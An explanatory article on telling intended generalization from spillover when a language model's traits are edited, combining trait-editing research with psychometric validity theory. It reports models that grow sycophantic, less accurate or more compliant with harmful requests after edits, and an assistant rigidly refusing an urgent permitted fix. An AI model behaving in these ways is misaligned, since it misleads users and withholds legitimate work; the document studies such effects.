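# Telling intended generalization from spillover when a language model's trait is edited

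## What a trait edit is and the two ways its effects can spread

Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, shape traits such as how warm or blunt the models sound and how readily they admit mistakes. A trait edit is a deliberate change to such a trait, which is then called the target trait.

Suppose a developer who wants a warmer model collects everyday chats, rewrites the model's replies in a kinder tone, and trains the model on the new replies. None of the chats touch on medicine. A user then asks the edited model whether ibuprofen is safe to take with a blood-pressure tablet. The reply may well be kinder than before, as the developer hoped, but it may also be more likely to be wrong. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, made a similar edit to five models,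 and errors on medical questions rose by 8.6 percentage points.

The kinder tone is intended generalization, meaning that the target trait appears in a context that the edit did not cover but where the developer wants it. The extra errors look like spillover, a change that the edit causes in something other than the target trait. Researchers use these terms inconsistently, and the two effects are harder to tell apart than this example suggests.

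### Four ways to edit a trait

The easiest way to edit a trait is to add an instruction such as "Be warm and encouraging" to the system prompt, a block of instructions that the developer places ahead of the conversation and that the user normally does not see. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, stay the same, and the edit ends when the developer deletes the instruction. The strength of the edit is hard to set. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, steered models toward emotions and personality traits, and tried adverbs such as "slightly" and "intensely" in the instructions. The adverbs changed the perceived tone of the writing but not the emotional colouring of the words that the models picked in word-completion and recall tests.

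A developer can also put examples in the prompt for the model to imitate, usually a handful of questions with answers that display the trait. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, used eight such pairs for each of 24 traits. On Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, the examples failed to shift six of the traits, including agreeableness and care for the user.

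Fine-tuning changes a model's weights through further training, and it comes in two forms. In the first, the developer supplies sample answers and the model is trained to reproduce them. Hunter and colleagues used 50 answers per trait, most of them written by another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the second, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the better-scoring kind more likely. Hunter and colleagues did this with GRPO, an algorithm that compares answers within a group. At each step the model wrote eight answers to each of ten prompts, and training pushed it toward the answers that scored above the rest of their group. They ran this for at most 15 steps. Both forms can train in more than the intended trait. Sample answers also contain their author's other habits, including length, pet phrases and opinions, and Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that their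 samples never displayed one trait alone. Training on a grader's scores reinforces whatever the grader scores highly, which may include things other than the trait.

The remaining method leaves the prompt and the weights alone and alters the computation while it runs. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token (a word or a piece of one) as a long list of numbers, the activations. Researchers run the model on text that shows the trait and on text that lacks it, average the activations for each, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a steering vector. They then add it to the activations at chosen layers while the model writes:

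h′ = h + β · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the activation at a given layer and token, v is the steering vector, ‖v‖ is its length, and β is a number that the researcher picks. The formula divides the vector by its length, so β alone sets the strength of the push, and a negative β pushes away from the trait. Prompts lack this numerical control, but pushing too hard damages the model's writing. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues added a vector to every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at a high setting, the grading model recognized the intended emotion in 92.4 percent of the texts, more than any prompt achieved, but fluency fell from 5.0 to 2.4 on a five-point scale. Prompts with examples reached 87.3 percent at a fluency of 4.6. Banayeeanzade and colleagues treat the loss of fluency as a failure of the method and drop any setting that averages below four. This is a sensible rule for any trait edit, since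 a model that can't write clean sentences will score oddly on any test.

The choice of method also affects what else changes. Hunter and colleagues compared the side effects of their methods by rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of results fall in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. For methods aimed at the same traits, the correlation was 0.58 between fine-tuning on sample answers and system prompts, and 0.42 between fine-tuning on sample answers and reward training. A developer who has checked a system prompt for warmth therefore knows something about the side effects of fine-tuning for warmth, but not enough to skip checking the fine-tuned model.

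### How a judge model scores a trait

Researchers measure a trait such as warmth by asking the model a set of test questions before and after the edit, because nobody can read the trait directly from the model's weights. A second model, the judge, grades the answers using a written rubric. For warmth, 0 might stand for a curt, dismissive reply and 100 for one full of evident concern.

Hunter and colleagues' judge first rated, from 0 to 100, how much evidence each answer gave about the trait, then scored the trait only in answers rated 50 or higher. This filter matters because most answers give no evidence about most traits. A reply that gives the boiling point of water, for example, doesn't show whether a model seeks power, but without the filter the judge would still have to score it. The trait's score is the average over the answers that remain from a set of at least 100 test questions.

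The judge is a language model too, with its own biases. Hunter and colleagues had a second judge, from a different company, re-score 1,200 answers. The two judges ranked the answers similarly overall, with a correlation of 0.92, though the correlation for individual traits ranged from 0.69 to 0.95. They only spot-checked the judges against human raters. Agreement between the judges is only partly reassuring, because both may make the same mistake. For example, both might mistake exclamation marks for warmth. If the model uses as many of them after the edit as before, the error roughly cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, but if the edit adds exclamation marks, the error becomes part of the measured effect.

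### The same trait in new contexts, and other traits in any context

A developer can use a judge to look for two kinds of spread. To find spread to new contexts, the developer keeps scoring the target trait but changes the questions. For example, if the model was trained to be warm in everyday chats, the developer scores its warmth on questions about medicine, tax or grief. To find spread to other traits, the developer scores those traits instead, using either new questions or questions like those used in training. A warmth edit that makes the model less accurate has spread to another trait, even if accuracy drops only in the everyday chats it trained on.

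A trait edit may lose much of its effect in a new context, even when only the question format changes. In experiments by Banayeeanzade and colleagues, a Llama model fine-tuned on sample texts wrote in the intended emotion 73.5 percent of the time in open-ended tasks. When the same model had to pick its current emotion from a list, it chose the matching one only 46.7 percent of the time. Prompted models chose correctly every time.

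Editing one trait can change others in ways few people would guess. In the same experiments, steering toward joy made models easier to mislead with false claims and less careful about privacy. Steering toward anger made them more toxic, as one would expect, but also better at protecting confidential information. Hunter and colleagues found that fine-tuning toward cooperation made all three models comply more with harmful requests.

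Hunter and colleagues mostly measured spread to other traits. They tested each target trait on held-out questions of the same kind as the training questions, so a high score shows that the edit took hold but gives little evidence about distant contexts. "Generalize" in their title refers to spread from one trait to another, which they also call spillover. They count a change in any trait except the target as spillover, however closely the two are related, and list this as a limitation of the study.

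Some effects fit neither direction. For example, a mathematician asks the warmer model to check a proof, and it begins its reply by praising her bravery in attempting the lemma. No other trait has changed, and the developer hoped the warmth would extend to new contexts, but nobody wants it in this one.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a real case of a style spreading beyond its intended context. The company had trained a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, and had unknowingly rewarded metaphors with creatures in them. Goblins and gremlins then became more common in answers well outside that personality. In Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the company explains that behaviours learned from reward need not stay "neatly scoped to the condition that produced them". The example is slightly imperfect because OpenAI wanted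 nerdiness and never intended the goblins, even in the Nerdy personality, but the habit still spread from one context into others.

Invented scores for the warmth edit put the possibilities side by side. All of them are judge scores from 0 to 100.

| Test question | Trait scored | Before | After | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat about a bad day at work | Warmth | 45 | 80 | The edit took hold |
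| Patient asks about a new tablet | Warmth | 35 | 67 | Target trait in a new context, where the developer wants it |
| Patient asks about a new tablet | Accuracy | 90 | 79 | Another trait changed |
| Mathematician asks for a check of a proof | Warmth | 10 | 43 | Target trait in a new context, where nobody wants it |

Warmth rises by 32 points for the patient and by 33 for the mathematician. We can't tell from the scores alone that one rise is a success and the other a nuisance, so someone has to decide where warmth belongs.

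### The older distinction in behaviour therapy

Therapists faced the same problem with people long before anyone edited a language model. In 1977 the psychologists Trevor Stokes and Donald Baer published a review of how treated behaviour carries over into ordinary life. Stokes (1982), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, traced his interest to a conversation about juvenile delinquents, who changed their behaviour readily inside a secure institution but often dropped the new skills after release. His summary covers both kinds of spread. He wrote that a good treatment often has to hold over time, persons and settings, and that its effects "sometimes should spread to related behaviors".

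Stokes and Baer called all of this generalization. Later behaviour analysts split it, and Arredulfo, McKeown and Morrison (2026) distinguish three outcomes in *Generalization and Maintenance of Prosocial Skills*. Stimulus generalization is the treated behaviour occurring with people, places or materials that were not part of the training. Response generalization is a change in behaviours that the training did not target. Maintenance is the persistence of the change over time, which has only a loose counterpart in language models because their weights don't change unless someone retrains them. For a trait edit, spread to new contexts corresponds to stimulus generalization, and spread to other traits corresponds to response generalization.

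The therapists did not check thoroughly either. Arredulfo and colleagues found 74 studies that taught sharing, helping and similar skills, and 19 tested neither generalization nor maintenance. The rest tested response generalization less often than stimulus generalization. One of the strategies Stokes and Baer catalogued is called "Train and Hope", which means teaching the behaviour, doing nothing to help it carry over, and seeing what happens. Fine-tuning a model on warm everyday chats and then releasing it to answer medical questions follows the same strategy.

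Response generalization can be welcome. In *One safe behavior can lead to another*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN, safety psychologist E. Scott Geller describes a campaign he and Tim Ludwig ran to get pizza deliverers at two stores to wear seat belts. They secretly watched the drivers entering and leaving the car parks, and found that the drivers used not only their seat belts more but also their turn signals, which the campaign had never mentioned. Spillover in a language model can also be benign, so calling a change spillover does not establish whether it is harmful.

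*Responding in the Presence of Nontrained Stimuli* (1984) also describes errors like misplaced warmth in a proof. Horner, Bellamy and Colvin used the term "generalization error" for a learned response that occurs in an untrained situation where it is inappropriate, or fails to occur in one where it is appropriate. They traced such errors to the training examples. One worker with a severe intellectual disability had learned to place a resistor with red, blue and brown stripes into certain holes on a circuit board. He then put other resistors with a red stripe into the same holes, because his training had never required him to attend to the other colours. Horner and colleagues recommend that teachers write down where a response should and should not occur, then train on examples of both. The developer in the opening example had only chats in which warmth was welcome. A few dry, correct replies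 about proofs would have given the model examples of where not to be warm.

Their advice assumes that everyone agrees what the response is. People agree when the response is placing a resistor, but the field has argued for decades about broader behaviours. Ludwig (2002), in *On the Necessity of Structure in an Arbitrary World*, complains that "response generalization" has been poorly defined and a source of controversy whenever behaviours change outside the class that an intervention targeted. In his own example, pizza drivers also used their turn signals more after a campaign. If the campaign treated the wearing of seat belts, signalling is a different behaviour and the increase is response generalization. If it treated safe driving, the same increase is a change in the treated behaviour itself.

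Trait edits raise the same difficulty, because traits are broader than the seat belt example. Suppose the warmer model tells the patient that she is right to trust her instincts about the tablet, when she is wrong. A developer who considers validation part of warmth will see the target trait in a new context, and may regret it there. Another developer will see sycophancy, which is agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy, and call it spillover. Even if they agree on every score, they can disagree about this until they settle on a construct boundary, a stated line between the behaviours that belong to the trait and those that do not.

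Honesty raises the same question. One of the 24 traits that Hunter and colleagues edited is "honest-humble", which combines honesty and modesty. Fine-tuning toward it lowered the models' narcissism scores. They count the drop as spillover because narcissism is a separate trait in their set. A developer who considers modesty part of the trait, as its name suggests, could count much of the drop as intended generalization.

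## Defining the trait before the edit

Psychologists were arguing about what a trait includes long before AI developers had to, because nobody can directly observe a person's honesty or anxiety either. They call such a quality a construct, meaning something researchers infer from behaviour. A test has construct validity if its scores reflect the construct it is meant to measure.

Suppose a company's coding assistant keeps leaving jobs half done, and a developer wants to train it to be more conscientious. She surely wants it to finish what it starts, and probably to check its work. But should it also follow every company rule to the letter, even rules that make no sense in the case at hand? If she doesn't decide this before the edit, she can't tell afterwards whether a rise in rule-following is a success or a side effect.

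### What should and should not go with a trait

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, use an imaginary test called X to explain how to defend a claim about a construct. Scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. Researchers can use X to predict sweating without a theory, but a claim that X measures proneness to anxiety would be open to dispute. A critic could reply that X measures academic ambition, since ambitious students might sweat at the news too.

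X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. It hardly correlates with social class, career aims or values, although a test of ambition should. Both the positive and the near-zero correlations support reading X as a test of anxiety rather than ambition.

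Cronbach and Meehl conclude that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a set of expected relations to observable behaviour and to other constructs. To define conscientiousness this way, the developer writes down what she expects of a more conscientious assistant, for example that it will run the tests before it reports success and be no funnier than before.

A list of behaviours would be simpler, but it gives no guidance on cases its author did not foresee. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with a personality scale built from the answers of hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot someone scored higher on it than other hunters, and professional actors also scored high. It is hard to write a list of behaviours that covers both groups, but clinicians who know the scale would expect both results because they have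 a rough theory of the trait behind it.

Other people also need to know what the network is. In another of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, A uses "aggressiveness" only for open assault, while B includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces B that a test measures aggressiveness will convince A that it does not, and neither is mistaken.

When an expected relation fails to appear, Cronbach and Meehl allow that the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the study may have been flawed. The researcher can change the theory, for instance by splitting anxiety into two types. But this redefines the construct, so she must check the new definition against fresh data, because it may only fit the quirks of her first sample. Similarly, a developer who sees rule-following rise may decide that it was part of conscientiousness all along. She may be right, but she needs new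 test questions to confirm it, because the scores that gave her the idea can't also confirm it.

Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. An AI researcher who borrows a measure from psychology can't assume that someone has already validated it.

### Reaching part of a trait, or reaching past it

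Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes two faults, which can occur in the same test. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means that its scores also depend on something outside the construct. For example, a chemistry exam in difficult prose gives poor readers lower marks than their chemistry deserves, and a reading exam gives higher marks to pupils who already know the passage.

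An edit may change only part of the intended trait, so that a coding assistant finishes every job but still checks nothing. It may also cause spillover by changing behavior outside the trait, so that the assistant finishes and checks its jobs but then scolds the user for missing a deadline. The missing checks are easier to overlook because the edit adds no unwanted behavior and the average score still goes up.

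A test can miss a fault in an edit if the test has the same fault. If all the test questions are about finishing jobs, an edit that taught the assistant only to finish jobs will get full marks. If the judge model scores long answers as thorough, an edit that only made the answers longer will look like a success. The risk is greater when one person writes both the training examples and the test questions, because she will probably leave the same things out of both.

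Messick admits that people often dispute what counts as irrelevant. His example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which one could well treat as contamination in a test of mathematical knowledge. But that skill is part of mathematical power, a broader construct set out by the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics. The pupils' answers could be the same under either definition.

A correlation can sometimes give a rough estimate of the contamination. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a creativity test that correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. If creativity by definition excludes knowledge, then at least 16 percent (0.40 squared) of the reliable variation in the creativity scores comes from something other than creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory puzzle that calls for some creativity, a tentative lower bound for the creative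 share is 36 percent (0.60 squared). The share then seems to lie between 36 and 84 percent. Someone who considers knowledge part of creativity would have no reason to subtract the 16 percent.

### Broad traits and their facets

Traits differ in breadth. Clark and Watson (1995), in *Constructing Validity*, give talkativeness as an example of a narrow trait, gregariousness as a somewhat broader one, and extraversion as broader still. Psychologists call the broadest traits domains, and a facet is a narrower trait that forms part of a broader one. *Bottom Up Construction of a Personality Taxonomy* starts with even narrower traits, which it calls nuances, partly because of confusion over how broad the traits at each level are.

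Clark and Watson want researchers to decide at the outset how broad a construct is. If the developer picks a narrow target, such as running the tests before reporting success, she can easily write examples of it, and almost any other change will clearly fall outside it. She may also gain little, because an assistant that runs tests faithfully can still abandon a spreadsheet halfway. If she targets conscientiousness as a whole, the assistant may improve at jobs she never thought of, but people will have more room to dispute which changes she intended.

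A broad target also needs a separate score for each facet. Say the developer scores three facets of conscientiousness (order, self-discipline and deliberation) and all of them start at 50. If the edit raises each one to 60, the average is 60. If it raises self-discipline to 80 and leaves the others at 50, the average is also 60, but the edit has changed only one of the three facets she wanted to change. Clark and Watson similarly advise questionnaire writers to include enough items for every content area, because an area with only one or two items at the start may be missing from the finished scale.

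Revelle and Garner (2024) argue in *Revisiting old ideas for scale construction* that personality researchers made a mistake in the 1950s when they turned from predicting behaviour to measuring constructs. They prefer broad scales whose items agree only loosely to narrow, highly consistent ones. This is a good argument if the developer only wants to predict whether users will like the edited assistant better. It doesn't help her separate generalization from spillover, because a broad score can rise without showing which part of it rose.

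### The situations a score stands for

A trait's definition must also say which situations it covers. Cronbach and several colleagues later worked on this in generalizability theory, where any score is a sample from a "universe" of possible observations. The tester has to specify that universe and estimate how much scores vary within it, for example across tasks, occasions or raters. Messick likewise holds that such evidence sets the limits of what a score means. With a language model, repeated answers to the same question replace occasions, and judge models replace raters.

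A little arithmetic shows why the range matters. Suppose the effect of an edit varies between contexts with variance σ²_c, and between questions within one context with variance σ²_q. If the developer draws n_c contexts at random from the range she has named, and asks n_q questions in each, the average effect she measures has an error variance of

σ²_c / n_c + σ²_q / (n_c · n_q)

Suppose the effect typically differs by 10 points between contexts and by 20 points between questions, so the variances are 100 and 400. With 100 questions from a single context, the error variance is 100 + 4 = 104, and the typical error is about 10 points. Spreading the same 100 questions over ten contexts reduces the error variance to 10 + 4 = 14 and the typical error to below 4 points. Adding thousands of questions in the single context would never bring the error below 10 points. Messick describes a similar conflict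 in school exams, where long, realistic tasks leave little time to cover the whole subject.

The developer needs to name the range of contexts she will test before she can draw contexts from it. She should score contexts where she wants the trait separately from contexts where she doesn't. If she averaged all the scores together, an assistant that checks every suggestion for errors while a user brainstorms names for a dog would count as a success.

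### One name for two traits, two names for one

People can agree on the name of a trait and still mean different things by it. Psychologists call it a jingle fallacy to assume that two measures capture the same thing because they share a name, and a jangle fallacy to assume that two names stand for different things when the underlying measure is the same. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) gives examples from personality research. One measure of "orderliness" has statements like "I do unexpected things" and another has statements like "I can never find anything", though a spontaneous person may well be tidy. "I finish whatever I begin" can serve as a measure of both "grit" and "conscientiousness". The paper cites a count of more than 38,000 constructs and 43,000 measures in one database of psychological tests, which leaves many opportunities for both mistakes.

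A jangle fallacy can make a successful edit look like spillover. If the developer trains for conscientiousness and her colleague's test of grit goes up, they may report a side effect when they have measured the same quality twice. Clark and Watson describe a similar problem in psychology, where researchers trying to measure hardiness or pessimism have repeatedly produced another measure of neuroticism, the general tendency toward negative emotion.

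A jingle fallacy, in which different things share a name, can make separate findings look like one. Some AI researchers define sycophancy as insincere flattery, and others define it as agreeing with users who are wrong. A model that accepts a false claim in a neutral tone is sycophantic only by the second definition, so a result about flattery may not apply to it. A label can also mislead within a single study. Hunter and colleagues use a trait called "harm-refusal" on which a model scores high by complying with harmful requests, so anyone who relies on the label will read the result backwards.

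Blötner (2025), in *Extending Lawson and Robins' (2021) guideline*, recommends checking for these fallacies by comparing how two measures correlate with outside variables. For example, if two tests of conscientiousness measure the same thing, they should correlate to a similar degree with missed deadlines. Wulff and Mata suggest an easier first check, using a language model to turn the definitions and test items into lists of numbers that lie close together when the meanings are similar. They warn that similar wording does not make two constructs identical. For example, descriptions of feeling stressed and of having a hormonal stress response sound alike, but psychologists have reasons to keep the two apart.

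### How AI researchers define the traits they edit

The quickest way to define a trait for an edit is to write a short description and let software do the rest. Some researchers have automated the making of steering vectors this way and call the results persona vectors. They supply a trait's name, such as "evil", and a plain-language description. Their pipeline then generates prompts that bring out the trait and its opposite, and computes the vector from the two sets of answers. This works for any trait that someone can describe. But if the description doesn't specify whether evil includes rudeness, that will depend on the prompts the pipeline happens to generate. Any other consistent difference between the two sets of answers also ends up in the vector.

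Hunter and colleagues specify much more. For each trait, they write starting scenarios and generate test questions from them. They also write two system prompts, one calling for high expression of the trait and one for low. Each question gets a high and a low sample answer, and the judge gets a rubric. To keep the traits separate, they score each sample answer on all the other traits too. If a question's high and low answers also differ strongly on more than one unintended trait, they remove the question and either have a model rewrite it or generate a new one.

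This filter reduces the contamination that Messick warned about, but it could cause underrepresentation. Honest answers are often less flattering and less boastful than dishonest ones. If the filter removes the questions where this shows most, the remaining questions test only the part of honesty that has little to do with flattery or boasting. The rubrics and filters also don't determine which shared behaviours belong to which trait when two traits are inherently related, as power-seeking and self-preservation are.

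Their reward training raises another difficulty because they use the same judge score as the reward and as the measure of the trait. Cronbach and Meehl recall an old distinction about coaching for school tests. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the test score, the test is a valid measure of ability, but if it improves only the score, the test is a poor measure. A developer who rewards a model with a rubric score should therefore measure the trait in a way that doesn't depend on that rubric.

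Researchers can also borrow a questionnaire from psychology. The best known measure the Big Five personality domains: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists have refined the boundaries of these traits for decades, and the longer questionnaires also score narrower facets within each domain. The boundaries may still be unreliable. *What are we really measuring?* (2026) points out that when psychologists use statistical analysis to sort questionnaire items into traits, the groups partly reflect shared wording rather than shared psychology. This seems an even greater worry for a language model, which learned its behavior from patterns in text.

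A questionnaire also collects the model's descriptions of itself, which may not match its behavior, as Banayeeanzade and colleagues found with their emotion-trained Llama model. A coding assistant may strongly agree that it finishes whatever it begins and still leave half the files unedited. Psychologists wrote the items for people, so the developer still has to decide what the trait looks like in a coding assistant.

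### Writing the boundary down

Clark and Watson advise scale developers to begin with a short formal description of the construct. For a scale of exhibitionism, Clark described a range from normal behaviour to an extreme of overly dramatic behaviour, vanity and an inordinate need for admiration. Clark and Watson also advise developers to say what the construct is not. A description of hopelessness, for instance, should explain how it differs from depression and anxiety, since measures of negative emotions tend to correlate strongly. The first list should contain more items than the final scale needs, because later analysis can remove items that don't belong but can't reveal content that was left out. Zickar (2020), in *Measurement development and evaluation*, adds that researchers should outline in advance how they expect the new scale to relate to scales of related constructs.

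Following the same advice for a trait edit means writing a short document with six entries. The coding assistant's developer might fill it in like this.

| Entry | Conscientiousness in a coding assistant |
|---|---|
| Core behaviours | Finishes the job or states plainly what remains; runs the tests before reporting success |
| Included facets | Order, self-discipline, deliberation |
| Exclusions | Longer answers, frequent apologies, reluctance to take on hard jobs |
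| Contexts where she wants the trait | Code, spreadsheets, travel bookings |
| Contexts where she does not | Brainstorming, jokes, small talk |
| Related traits and the change she expects | Overconfidence falls; humour and compliance with harmful requests stay the same |

The exclusions should name the things a judge model is most likely to mistake for the trait, so the list includes longer answers. She should also write down what she expects to stay the same, just as Cronbach and Meehl needed the near-zero correlations to rule out ambition.

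The table omits dutifulness because psychologists disagree about where it belongs. Paul Costa and Robert McCrae, who developed one of the standard Big Five questionnaires, make it one of six facets of conscientiousness. Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee's rival six-domain model, HEXACO, divides conscientiousness into organization, diligence, perfectionism and prudence, with no facet for duty.

Suppose that after the edit, the assistant's score for finishing jobs rises from 55 to 80, and its score for rule-following rises from 40 to 58. The 18-point rise in rule-following is intended generalization if the developer included dutifulness in her definition of the trait, and spillover if she excluded it. Some researchers make this choice without saying so. When Hunter and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 use research on human personality to forecast side effects, one of the six factors behind the forecast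 was "Conscientiousness / rule-following", which treats the two as one trait.

The developer can include only part of dutifulness, because it covers several behaviours. The International Personality Item Pool, a free collection of questionnaire items, measures it with statements about following rules, keeping promises and telling the truth. If she includes all of dutifulness, greater truthfulness also counts as intended. Rule-following can also be more or less rigid. Hunter and colleagues' trait "procedural-fidelity" is the tendency to insist on established procedures even in apparent exceptions, where a more flexible model would judge the case on its merits. Suppose a website is down and a user asks the assistant to publish a one-line fix without the usual code review. An assistant that refuses would score high on procedural-fidelity. Many people who want a conscientious assistant would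 want it to publish the fix, tell the user that it skipped the review, and arrange one for the next morning. She could therefore include keeping commitments and reporting honestly, and exclude rigid insistence on procedure.

Whether a developer counts dutifulness as part of conscientiousness should depend on what the assistant is for. In software that approves payments, strict rule-following may be the main thing the company wants from a conscientious assistant, while in a research tool it may be a nuisance. She should also consider what other people will understand by "conscientious". If she leaves out dutifulness and then advertises the assistant with that word, she will mislead customers who expect it to obey their rules.

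Before training starts, she can test the document by giving it to a colleague with twenty sample answers, including a few awkward ones like the unreviewed fix. They each mark every answer as inside or outside the boundary, without conferring. Wherever their marks differ, she should reword the entry, because the same ambiguity is likely to affect a judge model that uses the text.

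## Scoring the edited model on the target trait and on other traits

Once the developer has written down where a trait ends, she can edit the model and compare its scores before and after. If she scores only the target trait and the one side effect that worries her, she will miss any others. She needs a trait battery, a fixed set of traits on which she scores every version of the model. Hunter and colleagues have published a procedure she could copy.

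### A battery of 24 traits

Hunter and colleagues' battery includes traits most people would welcome in an assistant, such as cooperation and care for the user, and traits most would not, such as spitefulness and power-seeking. A few concern reasoning or taste, such as how confidently a model defends its opinions. They edited toward each trait with four methods: system prompts, examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on sample answers, and reward training. They used three models: Qwen3.5-9B, the same model before its training as an assistant (Qwen3.5-9B-Base), and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They skipped two of the twelve pairings of method and model, one of them because a base model has no system prompt, which left ten pairings and 240 edits.

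The researchers filled in a spillover matrix for each pairing, a table with one row per edited trait and one column per measured trait. The cell where the narcissism row meets the narcissism column shows whether the edit worked, and the other cells in that row show which other traits it changed.

Much of the preparation went into the test questions, because a question that brings out two traits at once creates an apparent side effect. For example, a question meant to test cooperation might ask the model to help a colleague hide a mistake. A model that agrees will score higher on cooperation and lower on honesty, even if the edit didn't change its honesty elsewhere.

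The filter described earlier, which drops questions that overlap with more than one other trait, is part of a five-stage clean-up. Before applying it, Hunter and colleagues gave the judge answers unrelated to a trait and checked that it returned no score. Afterwards they kept the rewritten questions that overlapped least with other traits, then used the surviving questions as examples to generate new ones until every test was back to full size. The finished battery has 3,683 questions.

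The filter still keeps a question that overlaps with only one other trait. For example, it would keep the question about hiding a mistake if honesty were the only other trait that question overlapped with. A developer who cares about a particular pair of traits should therefore read the questions for both.

After each edit, the judge discards answers that give too little evidence about a trait and scores the rest. The second judge made the same decision to keep or discard in 98 percent of cases. But an edit can change which answers are kept. If 90 of 100 answers gave evidence about modesty before the edit and only 40 do afterwards, because the model now writes shorter replies, the two averages cover different sets of questions. The developer should therefore report how many answers were kept before and after the edit, and compare scores on the questions whose answers were kept both times.

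### Turning scores into changes

Hunter and colleagues write the change in trait B when someone edits trait A as

S(A→B) = z_B(edited model) − z_B(unedited model)

where a model's value for trait B is

z_B = (1/σ_B) · average over test questions of ln[(s + 0.5) / (100.5 − s)]

Here s is the judge's score from 0 to 100, and ln is the natural logarithm. The bracketed expression is the odds of the score, so its logarithm is 0 for a score of 50, large and negative for scores near 0, and large and positive for scores near 100. The added half point keeps the formula finite at scores of 0 and 100. σ_B is the standard deviation of the question-level values for trait B across the unedited model and all models edited with the same method.

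The logarithm stretches the ends of the scale. A rise from 50 to 60 adds 0.40 before the division by σ_B, while a rise from 90 to 99 adds 2.04, about five times as much. This is reasonable if going from refusing a tenth of proper requests to refusing almost none is a bigger change than the raw scores indicate.

Dividing by σ_B puts all the traits on a common scale, where a change of 1 means one standard deviation. But σ_B depends on which edits the researcher ran, so a change of 0.8 in one study may not be the same size as a change of 0.8 in another. A developer who makes a single edit has only two models from which to estimate σ_B and should report the raw scores too.

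### How much else changes

Hunter and colleagues excluded 24 of the 240 edits because they failed to move the target trait by at least 0.2 in the intended direction. Ten of these came from fine-tuning on sample answers, which could not raise neuroticism in any of the three models. Excluding failed edits makes sense in a study of how traits affect one another, but a developer should still check the other traits, because a model that is no warmer after training may have become less accurate.

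Across the edits that worked and 21 that lowered a trait instead of raising it, the median ratio of average off-target change to on-target change was 0.27. An edit that raises its target by 1.5 would typically move the other traits by about 0.4, some up and some down. Stronger edits also had larger side effects, with a rank correlation of 0.45. The ratio ignores the direction of each change, so random noise increases it instead of canceling out. The team ran each edit only once, so we can't tell how much of the 0.27 is noise.

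Some of the change after fine-tuning has nothing to do with the target trait. Hunter and colleagues used other measurements to predict the side effects of fine-tuning a model on sample answers. The best predictor was the effect of the same edit on the other models, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Untargeted drift, the change that follows fine-tuning whatever the target, reached 0.58. They estimated a trait's drift by averaging its change over all the edits aimed at other traits, so this prediction ignores the actual target. It was as accurate as a prediction based on giving the same model a system prompt for that target.

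Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B toward other traits lowered its care for the user by 0.99 on average. Fine-tuning it on neutral answers, chosen to bring out no trait, still lowered care by 0.34. Most of this model's drift was back toward its base version, so fine-tuning may be undoing some of the training that made it an assistant.

A developer can estimate the drift in an edited model by training a second copy of the original model on neutral answers. If care for the user falls by 0.5 in the edited model and by 0.3 in the neutral copy, the target trait accounts for only about 0.2 of the 0.5 fall. The same model should write both sets of answers, because the writer can also shift the trained model's traits. In an earlier version of the experiment, a Llama model trained on neutral answers by Qwen3-8B moved toward Qwen3-8B's own trait scores, with a correlation of 0.90. When Nemotron wrote the answers,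 the correlation was 0.38, no better than chance.

The ratio of 0.27 also mixes related traits with unrelated ones, which Hunter and colleagues admit they "treat identically". If an edit toward narcissism raises power-seeking, that rise counts toward the average just as a rise in care for animals would. Only part of the 0.27 is therefore change outside a construct boundary, and the size of that part is unknown. The ratio also depends on which traits are tested. Adding several close relatives of each trait would probably raise it even with the same models. Hunter and colleagues' comparison with correlations between human traits helps in judging which changes to expect, but the ratio doesn't use it. A developer can recompute the ratio for her own edit after removing the columns for traits she placed inside the boundary.

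### Measuring several traits in several ways

A score in the matrix can rise because the edited model has picked up a habit, such as using exclamation marks, that the judge mistakes for the trait. Campbell and Fiske (1959) described this problem for psychological tests in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They call every test a "trait-method unit" because its scores depend on both the trait and the method used to measure it. To separate the effect of the trait from that of the method, a researcher has to measure at least two traits with at least two methods and correlate every measure with every other.

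One of their examples is a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates rated each child's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. The classmates' ratings of honesty correlated 0.74 with their ratings of courtesy, but only 0.12 with the word test's honesty scores. The ratings probably reflected a general good or bad opinion of each child, which psychologists call a halo effect, so someone who saw only the ratings might have concluded that honest children are polite.

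Convergent validity is evidence that different measures of the same trait agree, and discriminant validity is evidence that measures of different traits do not agree too closely. Campbell and Fiske point out that a test can fail on either count, citing a social intelligence test whose parts correlated better with a test of general mental ability than with one another. The table below lists their four criteria on the left and adapts them to trait edits on the right. This is a new use, since their matrix contains correlations between people's scores, not changes after an intervention.

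| Criterion for a test | Adapted to an edit |
|---|---|
| Two methods agree about the same trait | The target moves when scored by a method that played no part in the training |
| A trait agrees with itself across methods more than it agrees with other traits measured by a different method | By that independent method, the target moves more than any other trait does |
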